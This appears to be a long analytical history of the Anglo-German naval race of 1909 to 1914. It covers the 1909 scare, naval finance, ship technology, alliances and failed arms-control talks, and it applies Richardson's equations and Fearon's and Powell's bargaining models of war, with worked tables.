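Britain's main mistake was about how long the Germans took to build a ship. If building took two years, every ship begun by April 1910 would be ready by April 1912. That includes all 13 ships in the German programmes up to 1909–10, and the total rises to 17 if Germany also began the next year's four ships early. If building took three years, only ships begun by April 1909 would be ready in time. There were nine of these in the published programmes, and the two ordered early bring the total to eleven.

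Seligmann gives the real German building time as 36 to 40 months, which explains why the total was close to eleven rather than 17. At four ships a year, underestimating the building time by one year adds four ships to the forecast, while ordering two ships a few months early could add two at most. The Admiralty had found out about the early orders, but they mattered much less than the building time, which it had badly misjudged.

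Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910) records the official completion dates that the Commons heard in March 1910, which show how large the mistake was. McKenna had expected the four German ships of the 1908 programme in the autumn of 1910, but Germany expected to finish them between June and August 1911. Germany could therefore have had at most five dreadnoughts in December 1910, rather than the 13 Balfour had predicted for that month. The two ships ordered early were due on 8 April 1912. Germany had ten dreadnoughts that spring instead of eleven, so at least one ship must have been late.

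German ships took so long partly because of the navy's own methods. Officials changed designs in a hurry, had to correct avoidable mistakes, and inspected important parts late. Armour also caused delays. Krupp and Dillinger made almost all of it, and because they had no competitors, the navy could not force them to deliver on time. Visitors could see large workshops and well-run yards, but they could not easily see paperwork or late deliveries. The British attachés were mostly right about what German industry had, but the Admiralty misjudged what the navy could get from it.

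### Why the denials did not help

At the end of March Tirpitz told the Reichstag that in the autumn of 1908 he had promised one ship to Schichau and another to Blohm und Voss in order to get a better price. He said the yards would receive no money until the Reichstag voted it, and that the navy expected the ships 36 months after 1 April 1909. If Schichau had started early to avoid dismissing its workers, he said, the navy had not asked it to. He proved right about the delivery dates, and his account of Schichau's motive matches what Dumas had reported the previous August.

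But Tirpitz had always denied that he ordered ships ahead of the published schedule, and now he had admitted doing it. The timetable in the navy laws had been foreigners' best guide to German building. By departing from it to save money, he gave the British a reason to doubt the rest of what he said. The Germans made things worse by refusing to let Heath into the Schichau yard, because he assumed they had something to hide. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

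In his speech, Asquith also accepted the German statement as honest but said that it described an intention and was not an agreement, so Germany could change its mind without acting in bad faith. In 1910 Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises". Tirpitz could not have removed this concern by being more truthful, because Krupp would still have had its new workshops.

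Inspections might have helped somewhat. A British officer in the Schichau yard could have counted the keels and seen how quickly the work was going. But he could not have shown that the yard would keep that pace the next month, and a ship due in three years looks much like one due in two when its keel has just been laid. Britain would have known for certain only on delivery, when it no longer had time to build ships in reply. Ministers could not see how far German building had progressed, so they planned for the narrowest British lead they thought possible, which was much narrower than the real one.

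The British government could not prove its case either. On 29 March McKenna refused an MP's request to publish a chart of the fastest monthly progress the Admiralty thought possible in German battleship building. He also would not say more about German guns than the German government had published. He had good reasons to protect his sources, but his secrecy meant that critics at home could not check the forecasts and Germans could not correct them.

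### Eight ships

McKenna made a further statement on the programme in July, and the government went on to order all eight ships. By October, it had provisionally ordered gun mountings for one of the second four, according to Hansard (1909). The total navy estimate rose from £35.1 million for 1909–10 to £40.6 million for 1910–11, a sum McKenna called gigantic (Hansard, 1910).

Before the scare, Britain had built or ordered 12 dreadnoughts and Germany 9, not counting Blücher, which the British also excluded. Germany's 1909 programme raised its total to 13. The table shows how each British programme under discussion would have changed Britain's lead.

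| British programme for 1909–10 | British total | German total | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ships | 16 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Six ships | 18 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Eight ships | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |

Lloyd George and Churchill had been right about the immediate danger. With only the first four ships, Britain would have had 16 dreadnoughts to Germany's ten in the spring of 1912, if the yards had delivered on time. That ratio of 1.6 was the standard Churchill announced that March. But on-time delivery was not a safe assumption. Balfour pointed out that recent British ships had taken at least two years and three months.

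The second four ships mattered more later, as the German ships of 1909 and 1910 entered service. Without those four, and with everything else unchanged, Britain would have had 25 completed dreadnoughts in August 1914 instead of 29, against Germany's 17. Its lead would have been 1.47 to one instead of 1.71, slightly below the three to two that Tirpitz had been aiming for. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the four extra ships, because a Liberal government that had built only four in 1909 might have ordered more in later years. But the scare did give Britain a larger lead, because it prepared for a German acceleration that did not happen.

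## How Britain kept its lead: money, better ships, alignments and failed agreements

Parliament approved the eight battleships of 1909 before it had agreed how to pay for them. Lloyd George had fought the programme in Cabinet, but as Chancellor of the Exchequer he had to fund both the ships and the new old-age pensions, and he expected a shortfall of about £16 million. The tax increases in his People's Budget of April 1909 fell mainly on the rich. The budget raised income tax on larger incomes from a shilling to one shilling and twopence in the pound (from 5 to nearly 6 per cent), added a super-tax on people with more than £5,000 a year, increased death duties and introduced taxes on land.

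The House of Lords had long left taxation to the Commons by custom, but in November 1909 it rejected the budget. The Liberals fought an election over it, stayed in office with the help of smaller parties and passed the budget in April 1910. According to 1914-1918-online, the episode suggested that Britain could raise whatever it needed to stay ahead, even if that meant a constitutional crisis. By 1913–14 income tax and super-tax brought in about £47 million, nearly the whole cost of the navy.

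The German government had the same problem in the same year. The empire's states kept income tax, so the central government relied on customs duties, taxes on goods such as beer and tobacco, payments from the states, and loans. Bülow, the chancellor, proposed extending the inheritance tax to children and spouses. Conservative landowners and the Catholic Centre Party narrowly defeated the proposal in June 1909, and Bülow resigned in July. The Reichstag then raised much of the money from consumers.

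The table gives rounded figures from the two countries' naval budgets.

| Budget year | British naval spending (£ million) | German naval spending (£ million) | British pounds per German pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 32 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 1909–10 | 35 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 1911–12 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |
| 1913–14 | 49 | 23 | 2.1 |

Maurer (2014) writes that during the main years of the race Germany's naval budget practically doubled, while Britain's grew by over 40 per cent. Most of Germany's increase came before 1910. Over the next four years, German spending rose by about 15 per cent and British spending by about 40 per cent.

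Germany spent more on defence than Britain, but a much smaller share went to its navy. In 1913 Germany spent about 2.4 billion marks, or £118 million, on its army and navy together, while Britain spent £77 million. The German navy got only about a fifth of the German total, and the British navy got more than three-fifths of the British total. Germany could not have matched British naval spending without taking money from the army or raising taxes much further. Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 rather than accept another naval increase, and his successor was just as opposed.

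Britain's money was limited too. Lloyd George called the competition "organised insanity", and in the winter of 1913–14 he and other ministers pressed Churchill hard to cut naval spending. Churchill mostly won, and the naval estimates for 1914–15 came to more than £51 million, about £18 million more than the Liberals had inherited.

### Bigger guns and oil

The German navy laws fixed how many ships the Reichstag had to pay for, but not what each would cost. One of the last German pre-dreadnoughts cost about 24 million marks, Nassau 37 million and a Kaiser-class battleship of 1912 about 45 million. Tirpitz had planned to compete in numbers of battleships, and every increase in their size made the planned number harder to afford.

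Britain kept increasing the size of its guns. The 1909 programme included the first ships with 13.5-inch guns, and the newspapers called these ships super-dreadnoughts. The first, Orion, joined the fleet in January 1912. Its ten guns were all on the centreline. It could fire 12,500 pounds of shell to either side, compared with 6,800 for Dreadnought and about 8,900 for a German Kaiser. The table sorts the capital ships that the two countries had completed by August 1914 according to their main guns.

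| Main guns | Weight of one shell | British ships | German ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-inch | about 670 lb | 0 | 8 |
| 12-inch | 850 lb (British), about 890 lb (German) | 16 | 9 |
| 13.5-inch | 1,250 to 1,400 lb | 13 | 0 |

In 1912 Churchill went further and ordered five fast battleships of the Queen Elizabeth class with 15-inch guns, which fired shells of 1,920 pounds. To save a year, the Admiralty ordered the guns before anyone had tested one. The first of these ships was ready at the beginning of 1915. Germany's first battleship with 15-inch guns was ready in 1916.

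The Queen Elizabeths burned only oil. A ton of oil gives more heat than a ton of coal, so the ships could be faster for their size. They also needed fewer stokers, made less smoke and could refuel quickly. But Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. In 1914 the government paid £2.2 million for a controlling share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, whose oil had to come from the Persian Gulf by sea. Relying on imported oil was a sensible risk for the country with the strongest navy, but a much worse one for Germany, which would probably lose its overseas supplies as soon as a war with Britain began. Even the Admiralty was hesitant enough to design its next class of battleships to burn mostly coal.

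Shell weights overstate the British lead in quality, because German designers put much of the weight they saved on guns into armour. At Jutland in 1916, many British shells broke up on German armour instead of going through it, and three British battlecruisers blew up. Neither government knew this before the war, but both could see in 1912 that Germany would have to pay for larger ships again just to keep its place.

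### Did each side build because the other did?

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, proposed a pair of equations for rivalries of this kind. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, they are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of the two countries. Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has (k and l) and, because arms are expensive, more slowly the more it already has (a and b). The constants g and h stand for grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Armaments settle at some level if kl is smaller than ab, but if kl is larger, each increase provokes a bigger one.

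The two navies' own targets can go into these equations. Churchill wanted 1.6 British ships for each German one, so k/a is 1.6. Tirpitz wanted two German ships for every three British, so l/b is two-thirds. Multiplying them gives kl/ab = 1.07, and because this is more than one, no pair of fleets could have satisfied both men. Against 60 German ships Britain would want 96, Germany would then want 64, and Britain would answer with about 102. If Tirpitz had been content with one ship to Britain's two, the product would have been 0.8 and the race would have settled down. On these figures, a small cut in either man's target would have allowed the race to stop.

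Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its rapid growth as support. Lambelet (1974), in *The Anglo-German Dreadnought Race, 1905-1914*, and in two further papers by 1976, modelled the contest in battleships separately. Battleships are closer to what the admiralties were counting, but they provide only about ten yearly building programmes per side to test a model on. Smith also points out that very different causes can produce the same figures. Two countries' arms can grow together because each is watching the other, because each has a strong arms industry, or because both fear a third country. The results also depend heavily on what is counted, so a good fit between such a model and the dreadnought programmes would be weak evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other.

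The documents show that after 1908 Britain mostly reacted to Germany, while Germany kept to its own schedule. British ministers announced that they were responding to Germany, and Churchill told Parliament that he had tied the size of the British programme to the German one. Evidence that Germany reacted to Britain is much harder to find. Germany copied the new type of ship in 1906, but its 1908 law then set the number of ships for each of the next ten years, and Britain's eight ships of 1909 did not change that timetable. The next German law, in 1912, followed a diplomatic defeat in Morocco. The fixed schedule suited Britain, which could look at the German law and then decide each year how much more to build.

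### Allies and the recall of the fleet

Tirpitz expected Britain to need its battleships all over the world, which would have made extra ships less useful. The alliance with Japan made the first large withdrawal possible. In January 1902 each country promised to stay neutral if the other had to fight one power in East Asia and to help if it had to fight two. This made France unlikely to join Russia in a war there, and it gave Britain an ally with a strong modern fleet in the Pacific. After Japan's fleet destroyed Russia's in May 1905, the Admiralty brought its five battleships home from China.

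In the colonial agreement of April 1904, France accepted the British position in Egypt and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. The agreement contained no promise of military help, but it made war with France less likely, and at the end of 1904 Fisher reduced the Mediterranean fleet from twelve battleships to eight. He also scrapped or laid up about 150 old and weak ships, many of them on distant stations, and used their crews to keep reserve battleships half-manned and ready at home. Tirpitz's officials had assumed that Britain would run out of sailors, but retiring these ships freed some at little expense.

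The agreement with Russia in August 1907 dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. It freed few British ships, because Russia had few battleships left to watch. It did more to weaken Tirpitz's deterrent, which depended on a third power being hostile to Britain. By the end of 1907 Japan was Britain's ally, and France and Russia had little reason to attack it. The United States was the only other large naval power, and British governments had already decided not to plan for a war with it.

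Bellin (2023) argues in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* that the German navy encouraged Britain to settle its feuds with France and Russia. The dates only partly support this, because Britain made all three agreements before most of its ministers saw Germany as the main naval danger. It also had good colonial reasons for each. The German fleet mattered more afterwards, when it helped keep Britain committed to the agreements while Germany was offering terms for loosening them.

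The last large withdrawal came in 1912. Six British battleships remained at Malta, and Churchill wanted their crews for newer ships in the North Sea in response to Germany's new naval law. Other ministers objected that Austria-Hungary and Italy were building dreadnoughts of their own. In July the government decided to send battlecruisers to Malta instead and eventually build up a force equal to any Mediterranean navy except the French. France moved its battleships from Brest to the Mediterranean that September. In November Grey and the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, exchanged letters agreeing that their governments would consult if either expected an attack, but neither promised to fight. France now had no battle fleet in the north, which became important in August 1914.

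Even then Britain did not have every ship at home. When war broke out, three of its 29 completed dreadnoughts and battlecruisers were in the Mediterranean and a fourth, which Australia had paid for, was in the Pacific. One of Germany's 17 was also in the Mediterranean. In home waters Britain therefore had 25 ships to Germany's 16, a ratio of 1.56 to one, slightly below Churchill's standard. But only a seventh of the British fleet was elsewhere, less than the third or so that Tirpitz had needed.

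### What each side wanted from an agreement

Britain tried several times to get the same security more cheaply by negotiating. In August 1908 Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, raised the subject with Wilhelm at Kronberg, near Frankfurt. By Wilhelm's own account, he answered that Germany would fight rather than let another country tell it what to build.

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who succeeded Bülow in 1909, was keener on an agreement. He offered to slow shipbuilding, without changing the fleet's final size, if Britain promised to stay neutral in a continental war. The British wanted a smaller German programme first and would then consider a friendly declaration, as long as it did not commit them against France or Russia. The talks continued without result until the Moroccan crisis of 1911.

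Britain and Germany disagreed partly about whether to settle their political differences or limit their fleets first. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, compares the Anglo-German case with the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's claim that disarmament has no chance until the countries have settled their political quarrel. The German government argued much the same. Prince Lichnowsky, its ambassador in London from 1912, told the British that once relations were good, everyone would see how absurd the competition was. For the British, however, the German fleet was most of the quarrel. Churchill had said in a 1908 speech that the two countries had nothing to fight about and nowhere to fight.

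The most serious attempt at an agreement came in February 1912, while the Reichstag was waiting for a new navy bill. Two well-connected businessmen, the German shipowner Albert Ballin and the London banker Sir Ernest Cassel, arranged for Haldane, the British war minister, to go to Berlin. Haldane hoped to have the bill dropped or cut. In return he could offer help with German colonial ambitions in Africa and an assurance that Britain would not join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Bethmann Hollweg wanted Britain to promise neutrality. Tirpitz would accept a ratio of two German capital ships to three British, and Wilhelm agreed to delay the bill's three extra battleships, but neither man would give them up.

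Haldane took a copy of the bill back to London. The new squadron and the extra men, which Haldane had hardly discussed, worried the Admiralty most. During March the two governments exchanged drafts of a political declaration. Grey was willing to declare that Britain would make no unprovoked attack. Bethmann Hollweg asked for a promise that Britain would stay neutral if war were forced upon Germany. Most governments that go to war say it was forced on them, so Grey thought such a promise might require Britain to stand aside while Germany defeated France. He refused, and the bill went ahead.

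The two halves of the German offer were very unequal. Germany could begin the postponed ships whenever it liked, and Britain would have a year or two to respond. But if France lost confidence in Britain and came to terms with Germany, Britain could not easily have undone the damage, and it would have needed battleships in the Mediterranean again. The British offer looked just as poor to Germany, since Britain wanted fewer German ships in exchange for a promise not to do something it said it did not intend to do.

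The talks might have failed even with a better formula. 1914-1918-online notes that Tirpitz could in practice veto any agreement, because Wilhelm usually sided with him against the chancellor. Tirpitz would not have agreed to much less than two German ships for every three British ones, which was more than Britain would have accepted.

### The sixty per cent standard and the building holiday

On 18 March 1912 Churchill told the Commons that, without an agreement, Britain would maintain the 60 per cent standard in dreadnoughts and build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing naval law. After Germany passed the new law, he planned for 25 British capital ships against 14 German over the six years from 1912, or 1.8 to one. He had told Fisher that nothing would discourage Germany more than proof that all its efforts would leave it further behind.

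In the same speech, he promised that if Germany built none of the three ships it had planned for 1913, Britain would cancel the five it would otherwise have begun. Either country could take such a "holiday" without signing anything. He repeated the idea in March 1913, offering to drop four British ships for two German ones, and again at Manchester that October. According to Maurer, he estimated that Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million, or £3 million a ship.

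Such a holiday would hardly have changed the balance. If Britain had dropped four of the 45 ships it had built or begun by 1914 and Germany two of its 26, the ratio of British to German ships would have fallen from 1.73 to 1.71. Wilhelm nevertheless replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In 1913 the German government privately asked the British to stop mentioning the idea in public, and in February 1914 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Germany would refuse even a formal proposal.

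Some of the German objections were practical, since shipyards would have had to dismiss workers. Tirpitz had a more serious political worry, that if the Reichstag once skipped a year of building, it might ask why it needed a navy law at all. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become its largest party in 1912, and in the spring of 1913 he complained that the Reichstag had become less hostile to a holiday. Churchill had his own political reasons for proposing one. He admitted that he did not expect agreement, and a German refusal helped him persuade Liberals who disliked paying for battleships. Senior British diplomats also opposed the scheme, and George V agreed with his cousin Wilhelm that Churchill should drop it.

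In May 1914 Churchill hoped to visit Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta to discuss proposals including the naval holiday, a limit on the size of capital ships, fewer ships concentrated in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce spying and suspicion. Grey did not want a colleague conducting foreign policy there, and Asquith backed him, probably to the relief of Wilhelm and Tirpitz.

### A ratio without a treaty

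In February 1913, while the German government was still trying to silence Churchill about the naval holiday, Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that he could accept Churchill's ratio of sixteen British ships to ten German for the next few years. He did not ask for British neutrality in return, but he also did not offer a treaty or give up any ship in the navy law. Grey was unimpressed. He thought Tirpitz had said it because Germany needed the money for its army.

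Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, sees these years as a case of cooperation without a formal agreement. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by building while the other holds back, but both do worse if both build than if neither does. One way out is tit for tat, in which each side holds back as long as the other does and matches any increase. Churchill used a harsher version, threatening to build two ships for each one Germany added. In Maurer's account, both governments came to think that they gained from restraint.

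Germany's building rate fell in 1912 mainly because the law of 1908 had scheduled the drop. Under that law Germany was to begin four capital ships a year until 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. Tirpitz had hoped to offset the drop with a new law adding one ship a year, six in all, but in 1912 he got only three. Churchill's threat may well have helped to stop Tirpitz from raising the rate again, but so did Wermuth, Bethmann Hollweg and the army, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

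### Back to the army

Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates what he calls Germany's armaments turning point to the winter of 1911–12, when the government began to put the army ahead of dreadnoughts. The Moroccan crisis had just suggested that the navy was of little use for pressuring other countries. Russia was also recovering from its defeat by Japan, and in 1910 it had reorganised its army to mobilise faster. After the First Balkan War began in October 1912, Serbia and Montenegro took land from the Ottoman Empire and threatened Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally.

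Germany enlarged its army by about 29,000 men in 1912 and by well over 100,000 in 1913. Its total defence spending rose by 35 per cent in 1913. To pay for this, the Reichstag voted a one-off levy of about a billion marks, mostly on property, and a new tax on increases in wealth. Four years earlier it had refused to tax inheritances within the family. Germany could evidently raise more from the rich when enough deputies thought the need was urgent, but they did so for the army, not for a larger fleet.

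Many historians think the naval race was over by then. 1914-1918-online says it was decided almost as soon as it started, although German naval leaders were slow to admit it. Seligmann, Nägler and Epkenhans titled the chapter on German naval policy from 1912 to 1914 "Decay" in *The Naval Route to the Abyss*, their collection of documents from both navies. Stevenson is more cautious and says only that the race was losing impetus.

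His caution is well founded. Britain's naval budget was still growing in 1914, and Germany had not cut any ships from its naval law. That spring Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to make the fleet readier for war, and Bethmann Hollweg had to resist the request. Wilhelm also wanted more battleships, but Tirpitz had concluded that asking for them would only help Churchill get more money.

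Germany had lost the contest over the ratio, at least for some years. It was starting a little over two capital ships a year while Britain started about four, so the gap was more likely to widen than to close. But the German rate was due to return to three a year in 1918 without any new law, and Britain would then have needed nearly five a year to keep Churchill's ratio. Britain had built at that rate since 1909, but in the winter of 1913–14 several ministers had already balked at paying for four.

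## Whether near-equality makes war likelier: theories and comparative evidence

Between 1898 and 1914, Germany cut Britain's lead in capital ships from about 5:1 to about 1.7:1. Political scientists disagree about whether narrowing a gap like this makes war more likely. One school thinks equality keeps the peace, another thinks it is the most dangerous condition, and a third thinks both are asking the wrong question.

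### Equality as a safeguard or a danger

Balance-of-power theory holds that two roughly equal states leave each other alone because neither can count on winning. Quincy Wright, whose *A Study of War* first appeared in 1942, expected "great instability" between two states unless they were nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. Arnold Wolfers argued in 1962 that a balance restrains every country, even those that currently seem peaceful, and is therefore safer in the long run than the supremacy of even a well-meaning one. On this theory, the growth of the German fleet should have made war less likely, although Wright's exception for frontiers might apply to Britain and Germany, which are separated by the North Sea.

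A. F. K. Organski took the opposite view in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that a much stronger state gets what it wants without fighting, and that a much weaker one "would be plainly foolish to attempt battle for what it wants". The danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger grows to about the strength of the leading state. A dissatisfied state is one that gains little from an international order that others set up before it was strong. This argument is known as power transition theory.

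Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power. They looked at pairs of leading states over periods of about twenty years and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's output. They found no wars in the four cases where the states were unequal, and none in the six where they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases where one was overtaking the other involved war. That fits the theory, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. Twenty cases are very few, and because they counted pairs of states, a single world war could count in more than one case.

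Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, argues that each school has noticed only one of two effects of a state growing stronger. The weaker state becomes more likely to accept any given demand, as Organski argued, but the stronger state also demands more, as Wolfers feared. To weigh the two effects, Powell built a bargaining model in which the risk of war depends on the mismatch between what a state has and what it could expect to get by fighting. Robert Gilpin (1981) had explained the great wars of the past similarly. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) also treats a mismatch as a main cause of war, but between a state's military power and its political power, which determines what it can get without fighting.

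### The bargain in numbers

Suppose a leading state and a challenger are dividing something worth 1, such as territory or influence. The challenger holds 0.1 and the leader 0.9. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the challenger's chance of winning is p, it can expect p − 0.1 from a war, and the leader can expect (1 − p) − 0.1. The table shows what happens when p rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

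| Challenger's chance of winning | Challenger's expected gain from war | Leader's expected gain from war | Challenger's shares that suit both better than war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

At first, a war would bring the challenger no more than it already has. Later, the challenger will fight if its share is less than 0.3. The leader would give up a share as large as 0.5 to avoid fighting, so both sides prefer any division that gives the challenger between 0.3 and 0.5 to war.

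Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists under quite weak assumptions. The states must know that there is some true probability of victory and must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the thing in dispute must be divisible. The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' war costs, here 0.2, and does not depend on whether the sides are equally strong. The challenger's growth moved the range upwards, leaving the existing division outside it.

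In Powell's model each side knows the other's strength but not how large the other's losses from fighting would be. For simplicity, he assumes each side considers all values of those losses from 0 to 1 equally likely. If q is the share the challenger already holds, the probability of war is |p − q| − |p − q|² when p and q differ by at most a half, and a quarter when they differ by more. The next table applies the formula to a challenger that holds little and to one that holds half.

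| Challenger's chance of winning | Risk of war if it holds 0.1 | Risk of war if it holds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The numbers depend on the assumption about costs and don't measure how often real wars occur, but the pattern is more general. Equal strength is safest when the two sides also hold equal shares, as balance-of-power theory predicts. When the challenger holds only a tenth, a challenger as strong as the leader is much more dangerous than a weak one. A challenger stronger than the leader is no safer than an equal one, which contradicts Organski.

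The risk of war comes from how the leader bargains. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but leaves the leader with less if the challenger accepts. When p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, a leader whose own war cost is below 0.4 does best to offer nothing and run a 30 per cent risk of war. A leader with a higher war cost does best to offer something, which lowers the risk. Averaged over all possible leaders, the risk is 21 per cent.

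### When neither side knows enough

War is wasteful in these models because both sides would do better to agree on the same result without fighting. Fearon thinks there are two main reasons why sensible governments might still fail to agree. The simpler one is misjudgement. In the example with known costs, the leading state might offer 0.2, wrongly believing that the challenger would accept it, and end up at war.

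The leader has little reason to believe a challenger that says it needs 0.3, because a challenger that would settle for 0.2 would say the same thing in the hope of getting more. Governments also hide their strength when revealing it would help the enemy prepare. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not persuade Russia by announcing the improvement, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia therefore refused to compromise with a country it thought would not dare to attack.

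In the scare of 1909, Britain made a different kind of mistake by overestimating its rival. A government that overestimates a rival will probably concede more or build more than it needs to, and Britain built more. This is expensive, but in this model it is less likely to lead to war than Russia's mistake was. It becomes dangerous if the government concludes that its position is about to collapse and that it should fight while it can.

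Misjudgement cannot be the whole explanation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to the 1930s, when Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, better information should have produced a deal.

### When a promise cannot be believed

Two governments can know everything about each other and still go to war if one is growing stronger and cannot guarantee that it will behave well later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In the example, the leader has a four-in-five chance of winning this year and will have only three in five next year. Suppose war would reduce what the leader gets by 0.1 every year. If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.7 a year from then on. If it waits, it can have at most 1 this year, and next year the challenger can demand 0.5, because the leader would rather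 concede that than fight.

The challenger could promise to ask for only 0.3 next year. The leader would then be better off waiting, but the challenger would have no reason to keep its promise once it was strong, and no court could enforce it. The leader fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked.

Whether a government fights depends on d, the value it puts on next year compared with this year. Fighting is worth 0.7 a year on average, and waiting is worth at most (1 − d) × 1 + d × 0.5, or 1 − 0.5d. Waiting is therefore worse than fighting if d is greater than 0.6. Most governments value next year more than that, so in this version they would attack.

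Powell is more hopeful in his later article because he considers the most generous offer the challenger could credibly make. A strong challenger will never accept less than the 0.3 it could get by fighting, but it might settle for exactly that and leave the leader with 0.7. War is then unavoidable only if the shift in power is larger than the amount both sides save by not fighting. In the example, the challenger's prospects improve by 0.2 and the combined cost of war is also 0.2, so the case is on the boundary and peace is still possible. If the challenger's chance of winning rose to 0.5 instead of 0.4, a leader with d above 0.75 would fight whatever the challenger credibly offered.

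The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over ten years, in equal yearly steps of 0.02. Each step is a tenth of what the two sides save by avoiding war, so by Powell's test there is plenty of room for a deal. Even if the challenger always takes as much as it can get, as in Fearon's version, the leader attacks at the start only if d is above about 0.94.

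The naval race was slow in this sense, because capital ships took years to build and Germany published its programme in advance. Britain could also build more ships in response, whereas the models take the shift in power as given. Tirpitz's danger zone was a commitment problem from the challenger's side, because he could not convince Britain that a finished German fleet would be harmless. The Haldane talks of 1912 ran into a similar difficulty.

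Powell also mentions a reason for war that does not depend on a shift in power. If deterring a rival means paying for large forces year after year, a government may decide that trying to remove the threat permanently would be cheaper. Britain was far from that point. Its annual naval spending was about £17 million higher in 1913–14 than in 1906–07, an increase equal to less than 1 per cent of its national income, which was somewhat over £2 billion.

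The British historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon makes a more cautious claim about 1914, that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone. Germany was declining relative to Russia, so this case is a poor fit for an account of a rising Germany threatening Britain.

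### One weapon or total power

Organski wrote about the total strength of nations, of which a navy is only one part. The table compares Britain and Germany, without their empires, on several measures. The figures for steel, energy and population come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which also reprints the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing shares. The output figures are Angus Maddison's, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power.

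| Measure | Britain 1900 | Germany 1900 | Britain 1913 | Germany 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 41 | 56 | 46 | 67 |
| Steel (million tons) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 17.6 |
| Share of world manufacturing (per cent) | 18.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Total output ($ billion) | 185 | 162 | 225 | 237 |
| Energy use (million tons of coal equivalent) | 171 | 112 | 195 | 187 |

Germany passed Britain in steel in the 1890s and in total output around 1908, but in 1913 it still used slightly less energy. Political scientists often combine such figures in the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of world population, city population, iron and steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Germany moved ahead on that index in the first years of the century, and by 1913 it had about 14 per cent of the world total to Britain's 11. All these comparisons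 leave out the British Empire. Adding India alone would nearly double Britain's output in Maddison's figures, though Britain could not use Indian output for war as freely as its own.

At sea, Germany remained well behind, with 17 completed dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Britain's 29 in August 1914. The theories' predictions therefore depend on which kind of power one measures.

| Theory | If total national strength counts | If capital ships count |
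|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Near-equality should have made war unlikely by 1913 | Britain's lead was a danger, but a shrinking one |
| Power transition | The most dangerous period began soon after 1900 | Germany was still too weak to fight, though getting closer |
| Bargaining | Danger, if Germany's share of land and influence had not grown with its strength | Little danger overseas, because Germany could not take colonies from Britain by force |

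Power transition theory does best in the first column, since war came within about ten years of Germany overtaking Britain. But by Organski's reasoning, the dangerous transition would have happened even if Tirpitz had never built a battleship, and the fleet mattered mainly as a sign that Germany was dissatisfied.

To apply the bargaining theory, one has to ask what each kind of power could be used for. Germany had a small colonial empire for a country of its size, and many Germans resented this. But to take colonies from Britain it would have needed command of the sea, where it was weak, so its small share of colonies matched its naval power fairly well. Its army could have won it territory or influence in Europe, where steel and population counted for more. On this reading, any large mismatch between German power and German benefits was on the Continent. The argument is rough because nobody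 has a good way of measuring q, the value a state puts on the existing arrangement, and Powell admits that he does not know how to measure it.

That gap may explain why the statistics on power and war are so inconsistent. According to Powell's 1996 survey, one study found that equality was more peaceful, two found that preponderance was, and others found no clear relation. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Few of these studies accounted for what the states already held. If half the challengers in a sample held a tenth of the stakes and the others held half, the two columns of risks in the earlier table would largely cancel out.

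### What the arms-race statistics found

Other researchers have asked whether countries arming against each other are more likely to fight. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* explains that Michael Wallace's 1979 article defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more competing countries. Normal growth was 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race was above 10 per cent.

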